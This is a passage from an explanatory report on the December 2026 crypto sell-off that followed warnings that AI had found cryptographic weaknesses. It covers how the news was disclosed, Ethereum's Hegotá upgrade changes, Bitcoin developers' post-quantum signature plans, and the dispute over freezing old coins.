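James Butterfill, head of research at the crypto investment firm CoinShares, told CNBC that fears about cryptographic security were driving the selling on 3 December "in significant part". The timing and the movements in share prices support his explanation. According to Crypto With Block's *Bitcoin Plunges on NSA Quantum Warning* (2026), CoinDesk called the NSA's release a main catalyst and listed two others: renewed talk that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates, and the movement of coins from wallets dating back to Satoshi Nakamoto's time.

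That last item is not clearly separate from the fear about cryptography. An owner who moves coins after many years may want to sell, or may be following Drake's advice to hide an exposed key. But a nervous observer may think a thief has worked out the private key.

The earlier slump is a good reason not to blame AI for all of the autumn's losses. In dollars, slightly more than half of the fall between 7 October and the low had happened by 20 November. The percentage fall was larger after that date, at 33% against 27%, so it would be just as misleading to treat December as a continuation of the slump. The 32% loss in the three days from 2 December to the low stands out most.

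Fear of an actual break can't easily explain such a large fall by itself. By the same reasoning as in October, traders would have had to go from ignoring the danger to believing bitcoin had about a one-in-three chance of becoming worthless. Nothing in the public disclosures justified such a change. Butterfill told clients that nobody had demonstrated an attack on Bitcoin, and Ouriel Ohayon of the trading platform eToro said the market was "over-reacting to an alert that is not immediate."

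People may also have sold because they expected others to, whatever they thought of the mathematics. In that case, fear about cryptography would have started the crash, and forced selling and the expectation of further losses would have made it much worse. The borrowing does not show that Butterfill was wrong about the cause, because prices have to start falling before traders who borrowed are forced to sell.

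Ether fell less than bitcoin, which is another reason to doubt that traders were carefully estimating which keys were at risk. Between the early hours of 3 December and the morning of 5 December, ether lost about 18% and bitcoin about 26%, even though public keys are harder to hide on Ethereum than on Bitcoin.

Geoffrey Kendrick, head of digital asset research at the bank Standard Chartered, offered a possible explanation on 4 December. He wrote that Bitcoin's decentralised governance makes it harder to coordinate an upgrade than on most other blockchains, and that bitcoin's share of the market would probably shrink until it was seen to have dealt with the risks. He cut his forecast for the end of 2026 from $100,000 to $60,000, and for 2027 from $200,000 to $100,000. Even the lower forecasts were above the market price, so he evidently thought the problem was solvable. Two days of prices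 are weak evidence for his theory, however, and ether and bitcoin had both lost around 45% since the end of October.

### "Cry wolf"

In *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem*, Sabin (2026) blames the panic largely on how the news came out. The companies gave no details of their findings, so prominent people supplied their own alarming interpretations. In a post he later deleted, Prince suggested the findings were worse than breaking ordinary 2048-bit RSA keys. Elon Musk wrote that older protocols were "no longer secure", though he later tried to calm people. The companies issued their statement after much of the damage had been done.

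Sabin sees the episode as part of a pattern. In October, many people feared that flaws in the programming language PHP would take down much of the internet, but the flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. She worries that fewer people will believe the next warning, even if it is as serious as it sounds. Zack Korman, who runs the security start-up Embroidery, compared the situation to the government saying one thing about a natural disaster while someone who works with the government says another.

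Others thought readers had misunderstood the warnings. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, called the notice "a strategic call to arms" rather than an emergency and told people not to cancel their weekend plans. Wong Joon Ian, a crypto industry expert, joked that it once took a country banning bitcoin to cause this much fear, but that now the head of a technology company could do it.

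The market's reactions to the two scares, a few days apart, give some support to Sabin's view that the lack of detail mattered. The late November dip ended soon after Anthropic published its papers, which outsiders could check. The joint statement of 5 December gave them nothing to check, and the recovery was small. But traders also had better reason to stay worried after the statement, because it concerned cryptography already in use, whereas the papers posed no danger without a quantum computer.

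"Cry wolf" also fits Shkreli's rumour better than it fits the official warnings. The boy in the fable first calls when there is no wolf, but in this case two companies had found real weaknesses. Sabin counts the scare among those in which the discovery "isn't nearly as dire as many feared", but outsiders could not confirm this.

Giving more detail would also have had risks. The companies could have calmed bitcoin holders by saying that secp256k1 was unaffected, if that was true. But with each system they ruled out, anyone looking for the weakness would have had fewer left to search.

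## How did Ethereum and other blockchain developers respond?

On 3 December 2026, Ethereum's developers agreed to drop a major feature from an upcoming upgrade so they could concentrate on new account signatures. The same day, nine well-known Bitcoin developers promised draft proposals for post-quantum signatures by the end of January 2027. Much of what others in the industry announced had already been planned before Aaronson's post of 25 November.

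| Date | Who | Statement or action | New commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November | Consensys | Will test post-quantum defences in its two Ethereum programs | Partly, as it builds on existing plans |
| By 2 December | Ethereum Foundation | Research on hash-based cryptography will continue beyond 2027 | No |
| 2 December | Drake | Ethereum should replace ECDSA, BLS and KZG together | No |
| 3 December | Ethereum's client teams | Drop a main feature of the Hegotá upgrade | Yes, once another call ratifies it |
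| 3 December | Buterin | Researchers should publish, or at least name the affected algorithms | No, a request to others |
| 3 December | Nine Bitcoin developers | Will draft proposals by the end of January | Yes |
| Early December | Binance | Will spend $10 million or more on a quantum programme | Yes |

### Ethereum makes room in Hegotá

The dropped feature, FOCIL, would have let groups of validators list pending transactions that the next block had to include, so that the companies assembling blocks couldn't censor them. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated summary of another Unchained report, says that FOCIL's champions, Thomas Thiery and Jihoon Song, led the withdrawal. All six teams that write Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported the withdrawal.

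Fear of codebreaking was one of several reasons. Ben Adams, a developer at Nethermind, one of the six teams, thought FOCIL was too complex, and a contributor to Erigon, another team's software, said the current design wasn't ready. Still, Drake said developers had never before abandoned an upgrade's headline feature.

Hegotá will now centre on Frame Transactions, the proposal that lets each account choose how to check its owner's signature. Developers are deciding between a launch in March or April 2027 and one in June or July. Recent hard forks have come about ten months apart, so either launch would come unusually soon after the previous upgrade, Glamsterdam, which is provisionally set for 26 January.

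Once Hegotá is live, Alice could protect her account with a hash-based signature without waiting for the shared proofs that will make such signatures cheap. Buterin and Coratger estimated that checking one directly would take 150,000 to 200,000 gas. At the fee and ether price Basis Desk displayed on 4 December, that is 47 to 62 cents, compared with about 7 cents for a simple transfer, a difference that would hardly matter to someone protecting savings. But validators' signatures and the commitments to rollup data would still depend on elliptic curves.

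The Foundation announced no new date. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) describes a statement about existing research on hash-based signatures and proof systems. The Foundation had changed its priorities on 23 November, two days before Aaronson's post, as Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported at the time.

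AI is also adding to the developers' ordinary security work just as they try to speed up a very large change. According to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026), Kanchan Kaur, protocol lead at the software company Consensys, wrote that the team behind its validator software, Teku, receives about 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year. The number has risen sharply as AI has become better at finding flaws.

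### Drake and Buterin in December

Drake repeated on 2 December that AI could expose weaknesses in blockchain cryptography within months, without a quantum computer. EconoTimes also mentions his earlier, longer window of 2027 to 2028. He ranked RSA as the most likely major target, followed by discrete logarithms, both the older kind and those on elliptic curves. If he is right about the order, a break of RSA might give wallet owners early warning, but only if whoever broke it disclosed it.

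He put current curves at roughly 128 bits of security. He thought that a national government still couldn't break 100 bits but might break 80, and that a large cluster of GPUs could break about 60. By the next day, he guessed that AI had already cut secp256k1 to about 85 bits. On his scale, breaking it would take 32 times as much work as a government might manage, and about 33 million times as much as the cluster could.

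In October Drake asked people to prepare for a possible discovery. By 3 December he described a classical attack on elliptic curves as something AI models had already found, though Basis Desk notes that no laboratory had confirmed it or published how long it would take. His calls to act remained fairly measured, and he asked the industry to "calmly begin planning for bunker mode".

His case for replacing ECDSA, BLS and KZG together rests on how Ethereum's parts depend on one another. New account signatures would do little to protect Alice if a thief could forge the votes of the validators who keep the ledger. He listed the hash-based replacements that Ethereum's researchers had already chosen. He added that each implementation would be formally verified end to end, a demanding promise for software that developers are trying to finish quickly.

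Buterin was again calmer about the mathematics. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026) reported early on 7 December that he considered AI unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, though some might need longer keys, which would make them slower. He pointed out that while new attacks on lattices were appearing, AI had also found faster ways to multiply numbers and matrices. But he added that a complicated algorithm can have so much overhead that it saves nothing in practice.

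He expected at most one severe disruption, after which everyone would adopt stronger protections, rather than an endless series of broken defences. This seems plausible for hash functions, which designers can strengthen by adding rounds. It seems less certain for lattices, because nobody knows how much further the attacks will improve.

### Should the laboratories name the algorithms?

On 3 December, Buterin criticised "vagueposting", or hinting online at something important without giving the details. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses. Buterin wanted researchers to publish their results, or at least to name the affected algorithms. A researcher can name an algorithm without explaining how to attack it.

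Knowing which cryptographic scheme has the weakness would help Ethereum's developers decide what to do first. A weakness in RSA would barely affect the network, so they could take their time over the new proof system. If the weakness were in the curve that validators use, it would be a mistake to protect accounts first. Without this information, developers have to rush all of the cryptographic work, which creates its own risks.

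Vague warnings also leave people to guess. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early alarm came from misreading Aaronson. Readers could easily combine his report of unpublished results with his prediction about future breaks and conclude that a laboratory had already broken something important. Briefing only some people, such as Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, also raises a question of fairness. Anyone with such information could move or sell their coins before the public knew there was a reason to.

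However, naming an algorithm tells attackers where to look, and OpenAI's work on the Millennium problems showed that a rumour of success can be enough to start an expensive search. A hint about the signatures that protect hundreds of billions of dollars would give attackers a much stronger incentive than a mathematics prize. The laboratories can reasonably say that a general warning is enough for defenders to act on, because the remedy for a weakness in either RSA or elliptic curves is to adopt post-quantum cryptography.

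The developers' response partly supports the laboratories. Ethereum's developers made room in the Hegotá upgrade and Bitcoin's developers set a deadline, without being told the name of an algorithm. But they are volunteers and specialists who had been working on the problem for years. Millions of owners would also have to abandon their old keys, and a warning that doesn't mention those keys may not persuade them.

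Drake suggested a compromise in which researchers would prove that a break is possible without revealing how it works. He, Babbush and colleagues took a similar approach in their March paper on quantum attacks. They published a zero-knowledge proof, which let readers verify the improved attack without learning its details.

The laboratories could demonstrate a practical classical attack by solving a puzzle that nobody else could, such as finding the private key for a randomly chosen public key. This wouldn't work for an attack at 85 bits, because the demonstration would take too long. The laboratories could use a smaller curve, but outsiders would then have to judge how the result scaled up.

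Proof of a break would start a race to protect Ethereum before openly available AI models could reproduce it. Drake estimated that openly available AI models are about nine months behind the best unreleased ones. If the nine months began on 2 December, they would end in early September 2027. Hegotá could be live by then on either proposed schedule, but the protection for validators would probably still be more than a year away.

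### Why a blockchain can't patch quietly

A company that learns of a weakness can replace its cryptography before telling anyone, and many of its customers get the new version automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI can set a deadline for their own systems and order staff to meet it, but nobody has that authority over Bitcoin or Ethereum. Their developers publish proposals and code, independent teams review them, and the people who run each network decide whether to install the updated software.

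Blockchain developers have occasionally kept a bug secret long enough to fix it. In September 2018 an outsider told Bitcoin's developers about a flaw that could crash other people's software. Matt Corallo, one of the developers, then realised that someone could also use it to create coins from nothing. The developers released a small fix and publicly described only the crash, then revealed the rest after many important users had upgraded.

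A new signature system is too large a change to disguise like that. Reviewers need to know why it should replace the old one, and every owner has to create a new key and move or update an account. Developers who knew the secret would have to either argue for an urgent change without giving their best reason, or give that reason and alert thieves. The transfers would also be a clue, because anyone can see on the ledger which large holders have suddenly left their old addresses.

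Blockchains might have to repeat this process. *Crypto-Agility for Digital Assets and Blockchains* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that they are planning for one post-quantum change, but need to be able to make further changes and retire the schemes they replace. On Ethereum, Frame Transactions would help by letting an account change its signature scheme without changing its address. Retiring the old scheme is harder because some owners will still be using it and others will have lost the keys they need to switch.

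### Nine developers set a date for Bitcoin

Corallo and eight others signed *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) on 3 December. The signatories called the availability of post-quantum signatures their "top priority". They intend to propose a signature scheme, a way to use it in Bitcoin's payment conditions and at least one new type of output. An output is a sum of bitcoin and the conditions for spending it.

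They gave the US government's 2 December announcement as one reason for speeding up. But they wrote that they knew of no concrete attacks and had no non-public information, so they were acting on the same vague warnings as everyone else. Their aim is "transacting safely on Bitcoin without relying solely on elliptic curve cryptography", which would help against both classical and quantum attacks. One person who replied on the forum missed this and insisted that AI wasn't the danger under discussion.

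The nine developers promised only drafts, and they signed as individuals. CoinLab's *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures top priority* (2026) points out that an upgrade would still need agreement from developers, users and the people who run the network's computers. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Expect Hash-Based Signature Drafts by January 2027* (2026) found no activation date.

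Taproot, Bitcoin's last major upgrade, took two and a half years from published drafts to activation. Its developers, including Pieter Wuille and Jonas Nick from the group of nine, published the drafts in May 2019, and the network activated it in November 2021. At that pace, if drafts for the new signatures were published in January 2027, the signatures would arrive in mid-2029. An emergency could speed things up, but this change involves harder choices than Taproot, an improvement that hardly anyone opposed.

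Signature size is one of them. A Bitcoin block has room for about 7,000 simple payments. With signatures of 2,500 bytes, in the middle of the range that Ethereum's developers expect, it would have room for roughly 1,300. Nick has worked on a hash-based design called SHRINCS whose signatures can be as small as 324 bytes, but the wallet has to keep track of which keys it has used. If it loses track, it has to use a much larger signature.

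CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026) lists this among several questions the drafts must answer. It also reports that on 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which may strengthen the case of those who prefer lattices for their speed or size.

Another option is to keep elliptic curves and make the keys longer. Elon Musk said Bitcoin could raise its security to 2,048 bits, according to an EconoTimes headline from around 7 December. Longer keys would help if attacks improved gradually, but probably not if the cryptography collapsed or someone built a large quantum computer. Even 2,048-bit keys, which would give at most 1,024 bits of security, would produce signatures of about 512 bytes, larger than the smallest SHRINCS signatures. Bitcoin's users would also still have to agree on new rules.

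### What BIP-360 would and wouldn't do

The best-known draft so far is Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 360 (BIP-360). Bitcoin's developers added it to their official collection of proposals early in 2026. This only means that it is ready for discussion, and the live network doesn't use it.

BIP-360 would create an output type called pay-to-Merkle-root, or P2MR. Taproot outputs show a public key from the start because their owners can spend by signing with that key or by meeting other conditions. P2MR removes the option of signing with that key and publishes only a hash of the possible conditions. The owner reveals one condition when spending.

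This would fix the weakness that makes new Taproot addresses useless for bunker mode, but it would not give Bitcoin a post-quantum signature. Until somebody adds one, a P2MR payment would still depend on an elliptic-curve key that becomes visible while the payment is pending. The nine developers' package could add the signature to P2MR or use another output type. They didn't mention BIP-360 by name, but they said existing drafts gave them "a solid foundation".

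### Coins that nobody moves

New output types protect only the coins that owners move into them, and many of the 1.7 million bitcoin in the oldest outputs will probably never be moved. The blockchain doesn't show whether an owner has lost the key or is just holding the coins. If Bitcoin's rules for spending these coins stay the same, anyone who breaks their keys can spend them.

The opposite approach is to refuse old signatures after a deadline. Jameson Lopp, a co-founder of the custody company Casa, and several colleagues proposed this in July 2025. Under their plan, nobody could send money to the old output types starting three years after post-quantum outputs became available. Two years later, the network would stop accepting elliptic-curve signatures, freezing any coins left in the old types. If the new outputs arrived in mid-2029, the freeze would come in 2034, long after the period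 Drake is worried about.

A freeze would stop thieves from taking the coins and flooding the market with them. But it would also take money from people who had broken no rule, violating the network's main promise that only the holder of a key can decide what happens to the coins. Lopp and his colleagues suggested that owners might later recover frozen coins by proving that they know their wallet's seed. The oldest coins come from before wallets used such seeds, so their owners would be the least likely to benefit.

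Prior (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*, that Michael Saylor, the executive chairman of Strategy, rejects a freeze. Strategy holds more bitcoin than almost anyone and would suffer badly if a thief sold a million or more coins, so his position does not simply protect the price. He would presumably also have a lot to lose if investors came to think that developers could cancel people's holdings.

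A proposal called Hourglass lies between the two. It would allow only one of the oldest outputs to be spent in each block. Emptying all of them would take about eight months, and because most hold 50 bitcoin, the rate would be about 7,200 bitcoin a day. Miners currently create only about 450 a day, so sales on that scale could still hurt the market. A later version would allow just one bitcoin per block, spreading the release over more than 30 years. An owner with a valid key would then have to compete with thieves for a chance to spend.

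The dispute affects the January drafts even though the nine developers have promised nothing about old coins. The developers can offer a safe output type to people who want it without deciding who may spend the remaining coins. That is probably the quickest way to get agreement, but much of the market risk would remain. Careful owners would still suffer if someone stole and sold the abandoned coins.

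### Exchanges, wallets and other chains

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of Coinbase, said around 6 December that no practical attack had emerged. He urged companies outside the crypto industry to speed up their security upgrades, and thought AI could help them finish sooner. Binance's promise of at least $10 million is a new commitment, but a small one for an exchange that had just lost an estimated $6.3 billion to thieves. Neither announcement includes any steps for ordinary customers to take.

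Before the scare, Coinbase had told Bitcoin's developers its requirements for post-quantum cryptography. Ivezic (2026), in *Coinbase's Bitcoin Post-Quantum Requirements*, considers support for multi-party computation the hardest of these. Many custodians use this technique to avoid keeping a complete private key in one place. Several machines each hold a share of the key, and together they produce a signature without assembling it.

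This works well with elliptic curves because the machines can calculate with their shares separately and then add the results. Hash functions are designed to lack the structure that allows this, which makes them attractive after Drake's warning but harder to use for custodians, the companies he most wants to move. Custodians could instead require several complete hash-based signatures from different machines, but each one adds thousands of bytes.

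Some smaller blockchains were already working on alternatives before the warnings about AI. Algorand carried out a payment with Falcon, a lattice-based signature, in November 2025, and Aptos developers proposed adding the hash-based standard SLH-DSA a month later. Buterin expects AI to weaken lattice-based schemes, the family Falcon belongs to.

### Could Bitcoin move faster than the banks?

David Marcus, a former president of PayPal who now runs the Bitcoin payments company Lightspark, claimed that Bitcoin and stablecoin networks can migrate faster than banks. Drake similarly said that a transparent blockchain with fewer layers to upgrade might be among the first systems to finish migrating.

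This argument has some merit. A large bank has thousands of programs, many of them bought from other companies, along with cash machines and security hardware that stay in service for years. It may not know where all its old cryptography is. Bitcoin, by contrast, has one set of rules for signatures, and anyone can see from the ledger how many coins are still protected by old keys.

But a bank can start with its most important systems immediately, without its competitors' permission. Bitcoin has no agreed replacement signature scheme or activation date, and owners may be slow to use whatever it adopts. Four years after Taproot's activation, only a little over a fifth of transactions used it, and those users lost nothing by waiting.

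Marcus's claim is more convincing for stablecoins. Before Ethereum replaces all its curves, an issuer could use a contract that requires a hash-based signature to create tokens. It can also freeze stolen tokens, as issuers did after the Binance theft. But customers would still sign with ECDSA, and the tokens would still depend on the underlying network's validators.

Banks also have more ways to limit the damage if they migrate late. If someone forges an order at a bank, its staff have a chance to stop the payment or reimburse the customer while they replace the faulty system. Even if Bitcoin migrated faster than the banks, it could still be too late to give its users comparable protection, because it would need to finish before the first practical attack.
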